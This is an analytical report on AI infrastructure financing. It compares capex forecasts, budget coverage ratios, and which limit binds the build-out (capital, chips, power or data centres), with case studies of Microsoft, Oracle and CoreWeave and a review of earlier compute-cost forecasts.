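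The $2 trillion target is high, since steady capex of $500 billion a year needs only about $1.4 trillion of revenue under the earlier assumptions about returns, asset lives and running costs. Bain's ratio also suits a mature business better than a fast-growing one, where investment comes before the revenue it produces. Under that ratio, the central AI budget of $720 billion for 2026 would require revenue of $2.9 trillion a year.

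JPMorgan has raised its estimate of global AI infrastructure spending twice in a year. In June 2026 it estimated $5.5 trillion through 2030, $400 billion more than in November 2025, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). The period starts in 2026, according to 金融界's *摩根大通：AI资本开支或达5.5万亿美元，联想服务器业务盈利拐点确认* (2026).

The June research also included a coverage calculation. 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) lists $2.1 trillion from investment-grade bonds, $1 trillion from companies' own cash flow, $400 billion of new equity, $350 billion from riskier borrowing and $300 billion from securitised debt. These sources cover about three quarters of the $5.5 trillion total, leaving $1.4 trillion for "alternative" capital such as private credit. The gap is a poor measure of whether the money exists, because the same strategists expect the companies' cash flow to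 exceed $900 billion by 2027, so $1 trillion over five years is a small part of what they could invest if they chose to borrow less.

By November, JPMorgan expected 151 gigawatts of new capacity between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or $46 billion per gigawatt. It forecast $1.4 trillion of AI capex in 2027, almost double the 2026 level, and little or no growth from early 2028. Five years at $1.4 trillion comes to $7 trillion. Nearly half of the increase since June comes from moving the five-year period forward a year, because replacing 2026 (about $0.7 trillion) with 2031 ($1.4 trillion) would by itself add $0.7 trillion to the total.

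Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave the highest estimate for this decade in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh. In his firm's model, capex from 2024 to 2029 totals about $11 trillion, including $5 trillion of borrowing. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, while yearly capex rises from a little over $1 trillion to about $2 trillion and then $3–4 trillion. Over the three years, that averages $40–47 billion per gigawatt.

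His figure for 2026 looks high. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic each grew from about 2 gigawatts or less to more than 5 during the year and together took about 30% of the new compute, which implies total additions nearer 20 gigawatts than 30. He also puts servers and networks at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, so 30 gigawatts would cost at least $1.2 trillion, not counting buildings.

Patel points out that each year's spending must also cover capacity planned for later years. In a hypothetical year when companies install 100 gigawatts, they must also construct buildings for the 150 gigawatts planned for the next year and buy turbines for the 200 planned for the year after. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the servers cost $5 trillion. At Goldman Sachs's prices, the buildings add $2.25 trillion and the power adds $0.5 trillion, for a total of $7.75 trillion. If capacity additions stayed at 100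 gigawatts a year, the total would be $6.75 trillion, so fast growth raises that year's spending by about 15%.

Part of Patel's total also pays for chip factories. Somebody must finance these factories, but chip prices already recover their cost, so including it in the unit cost of a data centre counts it twice.

Two other estimates show how scope and dates affect the headline total. The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) projects about 100 gigawatts and up to $3 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030 for data centres of every kind. *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050* (Revell, 2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC projects $31.6 trillion by 2050. This is the largest total, but it averages less than $1.3 trillion a year over 25 years, which is below Goldman Sachs's figure for 2029.

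| Estimate | Years | Scope | Capacity added | Capital | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, constrained | 2025–2030 | AI, with power and replacements | 78 GW | $3.7tn | $47bn |
| McKinsey, baseline | 2025–2030 | Same | 125 GW | $5.2tn | $42bn |
| McKinsey, accelerated | 2025–2030 | Same | 205 GW | $7.9tn | $39bn |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 2026–2031 | AI, with power | 190 GW (calculated) | $7.6tn | $40bn |
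| JPMorgan, November 2026 | 2027–2031 | AI | 151 GW | $7tn | $46bn |
| Dylan Patel | 2026–2028 | AI, with power and chip factories | 150 GW | $6–7tn | $40–47bn |
| Dylan Patel | 2024–2029 | Same | Not stated | $11tn | – |
| Bain | Five years to 2030 | Unclear | Up to 200 GW | $2.5tn | $12.5–16bn |
| JLL | 2026–2030 | All data centres | 100 GW | Up to $3tn | Up to $30bn |
| PwC | To 2050 | AI infrastructure | Not stated | $31.6tn | – |

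The similar costs per gigawatt in the first six rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the rows treat replacements, existing buildings and power plants differently.

### Coverage ratios against a projected budget

Testing these estimates requires a budget that runs to 2031, but forecasts beyond 2027 differ widely. Vanguard's consensus figures for hyperscalers are almost flat, at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. For 2028, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow 12%, while Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall about 10%.

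The range is wider still for 2030. In *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, the market research firm Dell'Oro Group nearly doubles its forecast of seven months earlier. Its rival Omdia expects nearly $1.6 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc. Both figures are for a single year and cover all data centres, though "$3 trillion by 2030" is easy to mistake for a cumulative total like JLL's.

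Three budget paths span most of this disagreement. All use AI budgets of about $205 billion in 2024, $350 billion in 2025, $720 billion in 2026 and $1,150 billion in 2027. After that:

- The flat path stays at $1,150 billion, close to three quarters of Omdia's figure for 2030.
- The plateau path rises to $1,415 billion in 2028, the central budget for that year, and then stops growing.
- The growth path rises 25% a year and reaches about $2.25 trillion in 2030, three quarters of Dell'Oro's figure.

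For McKinsey's baseline on the flat path, the budget for 2025 to 2030 is $350 billion + $720 billion + 4 × $1,150 billion, or $5.67 trillion. Dividing by $5.2 trillion gives a coverage ratio of 1.09. The other ratios are calculated the same way, each using the budget for the years its estimate covers.

| Scenario | Required capex | Flat | Plateau | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, constrained | $3.7tn | 1.53 | 1.75 | 2.08 |
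| McKinsey, baseline | $5.2tn | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| McKinsey, baseline at Epoch AI's equipment price | $7.1tn | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| McKinsey, accelerated | $7.9tn | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Goldman Sachs | $7.6tn | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | $7tn | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Dylan Patel, 2024–2029 | $11tn | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

All three investment paths would cover McKinsey's baseline scenario at McKinsey's own prices, but only the growth path would cover it at Epoch AI's equipment price. Whether the baseline is affordable therefore depends as much on the unit cost as on the budget. None of the three paths would cover the accelerated scenario, even at McKinsey's low prices.

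The Goldman Sachs ratio of 0.99 on the plateau path is no evidence that the build-out is affordable. Goldman Sachs's 2026 computing budget of $494 billion is within about 3% of the TrendForce server forecast that helped to set the AI budget, so the ratio largely compares two forecasts of the same purchases. The ratio also averages years of surplus with years of shortfall. The plateau budget exceeds Goldman Sachs's requirement from 2027 to 2029, then covers 90% of it in 2030 and 86% in 2031. The early surplus could fill that gap only if companies saved it or bought equipment ahead of need.

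Patel's ratios of about 0.5 exaggerate the shortage because his total includes power plants and chip factories, whose owners mostly pay from budgets that the AI figures leave out. Including power affects the other estimates less. If utilities and energy companies paid for all the power supply in the Goldman Sachs estimate, its ratio on the plateau path would rise only from 0.99 to 1.04.

When the ratio is below 1, new capacity falls short by a larger percentage than spending does, because owners still have to replace old equipment. On the flat path, the accelerated scenario is short by $2.2 trillion. At $33 billion per additional gigawatt, companies would have to give up about 68 of the 205 gigawatts. They could cover 72% of the spending but build only 67% of the new capacity.

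## Testing whether capital is the limit that binds

In 2026, chips, memory, power and finished sites limited most hyperscalers more than money did, while many neoclouds were short of money. To identify which limit binds, an analyst needs market evidence, such as suppliers' profit margins and the interest rates lenders demand, as well as estimates of how much compute each limit allows. The estimates are not enough on their own because they are too uncertain and because a larger budget changes the prices they depend on.

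### Putting the ceilings in one unit

Each ceiling has to be expressed as the H100-equivalents that could enter service in the same year and region.

| Ceiling | Compute it allows in a year |
|---|---|
| Capital | AI budget ÷ unit cost, adjusted for delivery delays |
| Chips | Chips produced × H100-equivalents per chip |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory produced ÷ memory per chip × H100-equivalents per chip |
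| Power | New site power ÷ ratio of site power to server power × H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
| Data centres | Server power that newly finished buildings can hold × H100-equivalents per gigawatt |

The power and data centre ceilings should also include the room that retired servers leave behind, since new chips can take their place.

Confusing site power with server power can change which limit appears to bind. Suppose utilities connect 20 gigawatts of site power for AI in 2027. At a hyperscaler's ratio of site power to server power, 1.37, that supports only 14.6 gigawatts of servers. The central AI budget for that year, $1,150 billion, pays for about 18.5 gigawatts of servers at $62 billion per gigawatt. Power is therefore the lower ceiling, at 29 million H100-equivalents against 37 million for capital, leaving delivery delays aside. Comparing the 18.5 gigawatts of servers directly with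 the 20 gigawatts of site power would wrongly make capital the lower ceiling.

Even with the right units, the estimates for 2026 contradict each other. The central budget pays for about 22 million H100-equivalents, but the trend in chip sales implies that customers bought about 33 million, or 50% more. Customers cannot buy more than they can afford, so the estimated budget must be too low or the estimated unit cost too high. Estimates with errors this large can identify the binding limit only when one limit is far below the others.

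### Estimates of power and chip supply

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It considered power, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay from running a computation's steps one after another).

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site of 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
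| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be possible. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. It did not estimate a limit set by capital, and noted only that such runs depended on developers being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

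The power estimate started from about 40 gigawatts of American data centre capacity, growing 15% a year to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The United States may already be close to using that much for AI. Epoch AI's recent data imply about 30 gigawatts of AI server power worldwide, and 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. This gives about 30 gigawatts of American site power, with a wide margin of error.

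Power supply can grow faster than forecast if someone pays for it. The 2024 study estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity, provided it planned three to five years ahead. Power is therefore a separate limit from money over one year, but over five years it is partly another item in the budget.

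For chips, the study's central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, as the main obstacles. Memory is still scarce, and Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027.

According to 许, Bank of America warned in September 2026 that the main constraint on the build-out may be power supply, permits and construction times, not capital. Epoch AI had a similar view in 2024.

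### A model with four ceilings

*Supply Capacity Model*, published in May 2026 as part of the AI Economy Timelines project, reaches a different conclusion. In its base case, capital is the binding limit until 2036, and chips are the limit from 2037. An automated analysis pipeline produced the model and wrote up the findings, so the results need more checking than those of a research group that takes responsibility for its inputs.

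The model calculates its four ceilings from 15 inputs. Each input has values for 2024, 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2040, and the model interpolates linearly between those years. The pipeline labels about 18% of these values low-confidence.

| Scenario | Binding limit | Compute in 2030 (base case = 1) | Yearly growth, 2024–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Capital to 2036, then chips | 1 | 46% |
| More capital | Chips to 2027, capital to 2034, then chips | 1.8 | 50% |
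| Fewer chips | Capital to 2026, then chips | 0.5 | 38% |
| Less power and fewer data centres | Capital to 2026, then data centres | 0.8 | 39% |

Halving capex in the base case cuts compute in 2040 to about 0.55 times its original level, while doubling capex raises it to only about 1.4 times that level. The effects differ because capital is the limit throughout when capex is halved, but the chip ceiling soon becomes the limit when capex is doubled. Doubling chip shipments similarly raises compute to about 1.5 times its original level before capital prevents further growth.

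The base case already looks too low for 2026. It puts the required capex at $500 billion and assumes that companies cannot raise all of it, but they are spending roughly $720 billion on AI. It also puts the year's stock of compute at 18 million H100-equivalents, while chip sales imply about 42 million. The scenario with more capital probably fits the present better, and in that scenario chips are the limit until 2027.

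The model's treatment of past spending has the opposite bias. It calculates the capital ceiling by adding up each year's capex without subtracting equipment that has worn out. If companies spend $100 billion a year on chips that last five years, then after ten years they have spent $1 trillion, but only $500 billion worth of chips are still running. The model does subtract retired chips from its chip ceiling, so it overstates capital relative to chips.

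It also leaves out refinancing. When a $50 billion loan comes due, a borrower who can't find a new lender has to repay it with money that could have bought new chips. Correcting for both problems would lower the capital ceiling in later years, so capital could remain the limit beyond 2036.

Power is never the limit in the model, which the write-up attributes to a 24-fold gain in power efficiency taken from Epoch AI's 2024 study. That figure combines a fourfold gain from better chips, a twofold gain from using 8-bit numbers and a threefold gain from longer training runs. The model measures compute in 16-bit operations, and only the fourfold gain increases the number of those that a gigawatt can support in a year.

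With a fourfold gain in computing power per watt, the model's 80 gigawatts of AI power in 2030 would run about 190 million H100-equivalents, assuming that an H100 and its overhead draw 1.7 kilowatts. The base case needs 118 million, so power would still not be the limit. But doubling the stock of chips would use up the spare capacity.

### When a larger budget only raises prices

The model calculates its four ceilings independently, but in practice they affect one another through prices. Suppose chip makers can supply 10 million H100-equivalents in a year. Each costs $30,000 to put into service, $15,000 for the chip and $15,000 for everything around it. A budget of $300 billion buys all 10 million.

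Now suppose the budget grows by half, to $450 billion. At the old unit cost, that would buy 15 million H100-equivalents, but only 10 million exist. Buyers compete for them until the chip price doubles to $30,000. The unit cost is then $45,000, and the whole $450 billion buys the same 10 million.

Dividing $450 billion by the new unit cost gives 10 million units, exactly the chip ceiling. The capital and chip ceilings are therefore equal at current prices, so comparing them cannot show which one binds. An analyst can instead test whether another dollar of investment would add any compute.

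Suppliers may make customers wait instead of raising prices this far. Part of the larger budget then stays unspent, but the amount of compute is the same in both cases.

Supply usually responds a little to higher prices, because makers can run factories harder or move production from other products. One way to describe this is:

chips supplied = 10 million × (chip price ÷ $15,000)ᵉ

Here e measures how strongly supply responds to price. If e is 0.5, a 10% higher price increases the number of chips supplied by about 5%. The table shows what the extra $150 billion buys.

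| Response of supply (e) | Chip price | H100-equivalents bought | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | $30,000 | 10.0 million | 0% |
| 0.5 | $22,100 | 12.1 million | 21% |
| 1 | $19,500 | 13.0 million | 30% |
| 2 | $17,600 | 13.8 million | 38% |
| Unlimited supply | $15,000 | 15.0 million | 50% |

For small changes, the fraction of budget growth that turns into extra compute is roughly e ÷ (e + s), where s is the chips' share of the unit cost. If e and s are both 0.5, half of the growth becomes compute and the rest goes to higher prices.

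The supply of compute responds more strongly to extra investment over longer periods. Chip factories take years to upgrade or build, so extra money in 2027 might mostly raise prices that year and add compute in 2029.

The same reasoning applies when budgets shrink. If the budget in the example fell 20%, to $240 billion, and supply stayed fixed, the chip price would drop to $9,000 and buyers would still take all 10 million. If production costs are about 28% of the normal price, close to what Nvidia's guidance implies, each chip costs $4,200 to make. The budget could therefore fall 36%, to $192 billion, before suppliers sold chips at a loss. They would probably cut production sooner to protect prices, but a moderate loss of funding could still reduce their profits much more than it reduced compute.

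### Signs of each kind of shortage

The ceilings are hard to tell apart by calculation, so evidence from the markets for chips, computing and credit matters more. Weak demand needs its own column in the table because it can look like a shortage of money.

| Sign | Money is short | Equipment is short | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers' margins | Fall | Stay high or rise | Fall |
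| Rental prices for chips | Stay high | Stay high | Fall |
| Orders for chips | Customers cancel because they cannot pay | Waiting times lengthen | Customers cancel because they need less |
| Cloud companies' order backlogs | Grow | Grow | Shrink |
| Bond spreads | Widen | Change little | Widen |
| New financing | Borrowers drop deals and the projects behind them | Companies have money they cannot yet spend | Companies seek less |

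A high rental price shows that compute is scarce, but not why. Comparing it with the price of new chips helps identify the cause. If rental prices are high and chips are getting cheaper, customers want more compute than its owners can afford to buy. If power or buildings are in short supply, chips pile up in storage.

In 2026, most of these signs have pointed to a shortage of equipment. Nvidia's latest reported gross margin is about 75%, and older chips have kept their rental prices. Nvidia expects its margin to fall because memory costs more, not because customers are demanding discounts, so some of the profit from scarcity is moving to memory makers. A high margin can also come from a lack of competitors, so changes in the margin are better evidence of a shortage than its level.

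Nvidia has also committed to $279 billion of purchases from its suppliers, according to *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* (Thoelcke, 2026). It would have little reason to reserve so much production if it expected its customers to run out of money.

The evidence from orders is more mixed. Microsoft's backlog is much larger than a year ago, but it was roughly flat compared with the previous quarter, and new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期*. This could be an early sign of weaker demand, although large contracts make bookings uneven. Memory makers show no such weakness. 罗's newspaper reported in an October headline that SK Hynix, another leading producer, had sold all its ordinary and high-bandwidth memory capacity until 2029.

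Bond spreads are the main sign pointing the other way, and they have widened much more for some companies than for others.

### Microsoft's late capacity

Microsoft lowered its capex guidance for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion in October. It had expected to receive extra computing capacity from other companies, but some of those contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). (Microsoft's larger cut in July came from reclassifying leases, so it is not a sign of any shortage.)

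Microsoft had both money and customers. Its free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, and the company expects growth of 49–50% in the following quarter. Yet 罗 reports that Microsoft paid only $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, against the $45.9 billion analysts had forecast. A larger budget would not have brought the late capacity into service sooner.

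The suppliers may have been short of money. The contracts probably involve neoclouds that rent out Nvidia chips, and if a neocloud cannot borrow enough to finish a site, its customer sees a shortage of equipment. Power and construction problems could cause the same delay. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg and CNBC report that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with these specialist suppliers.

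### The rise in borrowing costs in July

Investors became much less eager to lend to AI companies in the summer. Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sold $75 billion of bonds within a few weeks, and six large technology companies had sold $244 billion by mid-July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 (后, 2026, *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷*). Many investors already held so much AI debt that they had to sell older bonds to make room for new ones.

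In February, investors ordered nearly five dollars of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar on offer. By July the ratio was below two, as Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. For investment-grade bonds as a whole, the ratio fell by only about 0.5, so the decline was mainly in demand for AI debt relative to supply.

Estimates for individual sales differ. *AI发债潮仍在继续，但市场正变得“更加挑剔”* (董, 2026) cites figures from the bank UBS showing that orders for Amazon's July sale were 1.6 times the amount on offer, down from 3.4 times in March. Ma reports a smaller fall, to 2.5 times. The lower July figure may count only the orders left after some investors withdrew.

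Bonds from the five largest hyperscalers yielded about 0.6 percentage points more than other bonds with the same rating and maturity, the largest such premium of any investment-grade industry. That premium makes little difference to whether a data centre pays for itself. If the return that investors require on servers with a five-year life rises from 10% to 10.6%, the servers have to earn only about 1.5% more each year.

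Short-term borrowing costs stayed stable, while long-term bonds lost the most value. Investors seem confident that the companies can pay their debts over the next few years but less sure what AI investments will earn in 20 or 30 years. A hyperscaler can still raise money by issuing shorter bonds, though it then has to refinance sooner.

Some borrowers postponed bond sales, but most of the largest companies did not cut their spending plans. Between July and October, Amazon and Alphabet kept their capex guidance for 2026 unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and only Microsoft lowered its guidance, according to Fitzgerald. UBS had meanwhile raised its forecast of hyperscaler bond sales for the year from $230–240 billion to $275–285 billion. The July episode raised these companies' financing costs, but they could still raise money.

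Spreads may give little warning if that changes. Bryan Whalen, a bond fund manager whom Thoelcke quotes, argues that the biggest spenders hardly care whether they borrow at 6% or 8%, because their concern is "just getting the capital". Such borrowers keep spending as interest rates rise and stop only when investors refuse to hold more of their debt. The amount of debt companies manage to sell is therefore worth watching as closely as its price.

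### Oracle's limit on fundraising

Oracle is the hyperscaler closest to a capital limit. On 28 October, it promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money through May 2030, half from shares and half from debt, not counting refinancing of existing debt. Its shares closed almost 11% higher that day, which suggests shareholders wanted it to raise less money.

Five days later, Oracle filed to raise the entire $20 billion, as Ehsan (2026) describes in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*. Its shares closed that day 17.5% below their 28 October level, though part of the fall came before the filing.

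The new bonds had much wider spreads than those Oracle sold in February:

| Bonds due | Amount | Interest rate | Spread | Spread on similar bonds in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2bn | 7.00% | 2.40 points | 0.95 points |
| 2031 | $1.75bn | 7.45% | 2.75 points | 1.15 points |
| 2033 | $2.25bn | 7.85% | 3.05 points | 1.30 points |
| 2037 | $2.5bn | 8.00% | 3.10 points | 1.45 points |
| 2046 | $1.5bn | 8.65% | 3.35 points | 1.70 points |

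The wider spreads cost Oracle about $160 million a year on the $10 billion of bonds. The company can afford that, but it has little room to borrow more. Its debt totals $169 billion, and S&P rates it one step above speculative grade.

The November deals complete a fundraising plan that Oracle had announced earlier in the year. It had told investors that it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including $20 billion from a share sale, which brought in $19.9 billion. However, Oracle had not expected to issue any more debt in calendar 2026.

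The cap limits how much Oracle raises, but the company can still add compute that others pay for. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts of data centre capacity in the next couple of years. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, that would cost about $210 billion, nearly four times Oracle's capex in fiscal 2026. Oracle expects to cover part of the cost with supplier credit, customer prepayments and customer-supplied hardware. Prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts already comes to $75 billion.

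These arrangements move the cost to Oracle's customers and suppliers, so the build-out depends on whether they can raise the money. OpenAI, one of Oracle's main customers, still relies on investors.

Oracle faces power constraints as well as financial ones. In September, according to a single unnamed source, it invoked force majeure, a contract clause covering events outside a company's control, on a data centre project because of power delays. The report's headline appears alongside BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). At a site without power, a larger budget would add no compute until the power arrived.

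### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Capital was probably not the binding limit for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2026. They kept or raised their spending plans after borrowing costs rose, except where Microsoft's suppliers were late. Their suppliers have little spare capacity, and Amazon is storing server racks until its data centres are ready. An estimate of what these four can add in 2027 should therefore start with chips, memory, power and sites, and use the capital ceiling as a check. Capital becomes a more likely limit in 2028, when another 50% rise in capex would require far more outside money.

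Oracle should have a separate estimate because its cap and credit rating limit how much compute it can own, but may not limit how much it can operate.

Neoclouds are more often short of money, and CoreWeave is the clearest example. According to Thoelcke, its interest expense of about $640 million exceeded its operating income in the latest reported quarter. It has $52 billion of debt and may need another $20–40 billion over the next two years. Its bonds due in 2032 have traded at 80 cents on the dollar or less, yielding about 15%. New servers would need to earn about 13% more each year to return 15% instead of 10%, which is difficult when larger rivals can borrow for much less.

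A neocloud with a long contract from a creditworthy customer, or a guarantee from a chip supplier, can still borrow on better terms. Nvidia is working with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for companies that use its products. Much of the sector's growth therefore depends on Nvidia's willingness to support it. That support suggests that many customers could not otherwise afford the chips.

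A neocloud's lack of money does not necessarily reduce the world's compute, because if chips are scarce, a hyperscaler can buy the ones the neocloud has to give up. The $20–40 billion that CoreWeave may need would pay for about 0.7–1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 2–4% of the chips sold worldwide in 2026. The world total would fall only if no other buyer had the money, power and space to buy and run them.

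## Limits on a single developer, and how earlier estimates fared

One developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for several years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This difference in growth rates can't last indefinitely, because no developer can use more compute than exists.

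### How a developer outgrows the world

The compute that goes into one training run is a product of several factors:

training compute = world compute × developer's share × fraction used for the run × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so OpenAI's share rose by half, from about 7% to 11%.

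OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40% of the 16 million in operation. The rest ran workloads such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for biology and robotics.

Developers can take a larger share by renting equipment instead of buying it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, so $50 billion would cover almost 6 gigawatts, not counting the cloud companies' profit. Building that much capacity would cost over $220 billion. A developer that rents is therefore limited by what it can pay each year from revenue and investors' money, while the cloud company has to provide the capital.

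A developer can also gain compute without any construction by renting existing capacity. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the original Colossus (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

A developer can also move compute from serving users to training, but the gain is limited. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Stopping all inference would roughly double the compute for R&D, but only once, and it would cut off the revenue that pays for the chips. Shifting compute within R&D could increase training compute more. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs, so a developer that ran fewer experiments could make its largest run several times bigger.

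The table compares the world's stock of compute with the total OpenAI and Anthropic would have if both quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025. The lower world figures are the earlier estimates that start from the chip count. The higher ones apply if additions to the stock are 50% larger from 2027.

| End of year | OpenAI and Anthropic | World | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
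| 2025 | 2.9 million | 16 million | 18% |
| 2026 | 12 million | 42 million | 28% |
| 2027 | 47 million | 75–92 million | 51–63% |
| 2028 | 188 million | 124–166 million | Over 100% |

On these assumptions, the two companies cannot keep quadrupling their compute every year through 2028. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's compute and reach about 80% within five years. They approach the limit more slowly because the example assumes the world's compute keeps tripling every year.

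Once a few developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If compute per dollar improves by 40% a year, quadrupling the total each year would require spending to nearly triple annually. Starting from the central AI budget of $1,150 billion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $3.3 trillion in 2028 and $9.4 trillion in 2029.

### Carey's forecast of 2018

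People have been predicting a financial limit on training compute since 2018. That year, OpenAI's article "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford this:

years left = number of tenfold increases in cost before the budget limit × years per tenfold increase

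The largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had cost roughly $10 million. Carey assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly R&D budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Carey expected the price of compute to fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

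Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases. Carey concluded that companies could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6, with another 3 to 4 years if specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper. (A small slip makes these periods slightly too long. Carey treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase in compute as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting it gives companies 3.5 to 4.2 years.)

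The trend ended, but not because companies ran out of money. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. Carey's extrapolation reaches about 10²⁷ operations in early 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fiftieth as much, and cost roughly $100 million.

The growth rate was therefore the incorrect input. Carey's private budget limit has also turned out to be lower than what a company can invest. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion on capex in 2026, though not on a single experiment.

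### Lohn and Musser's forecast of 2022

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with a doubling time of 3.4 months. This rate already looked too fast, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for the largest model when it was released.

They priced training at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the output of the United States by June 2026. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already.

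A test based on chip supply gave a similar answer. Lohn and Musser calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model that kept to the trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but growth slowed less than they expected. A doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5-fold a year, while training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 60. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, also from 2022, had measured a doubling about every six months since the start of the deep learning era, which is much closer to what followed. Lohn and Musser thought future progress would rely more on better algorithms than on more compute, but developers went on to improve their algorithms and use more compute.

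Their price assumption was wrong too, but this hardly affected the result. They assumed constant prices because cloud GPU prices had not fallen for several years. Chips have since become much cheaper for their performance. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, their date for passing US output would move only from June 2026 to May 2027.

The choice of budget limit matters little for the same reason. Carey puts the peak cost of the Apollo space programme at about 0.5% of US output, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts it at 0.8%, and Lohn and Musser put it at 2.2%. The highest of these limits is 4.4 times the lowest, but at the growth rate Lohn and Musser assumed, using it would let growth continue only about seven months longer. If compute grows fivefold each year and compute per dollar grows 40%, the difference is about 14 months. A forecast of slower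 growth therefore needs a more careful budget estimate.

### Cotra's spending assumptions

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. It assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. After 2025, spending would double every two years at first and eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years.

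Cotra's spending path was realistic. It put the cost of the largest training run at $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion at the end of 2025. Steady growth between those points gives about $110 million in mid-2022, close to the estimated cost of GPT-4. The median forecast in a 2022 forecasting tournament was much too low, at $35 million for the most expensive run by 2024. GPT-4 had already exceeded that.

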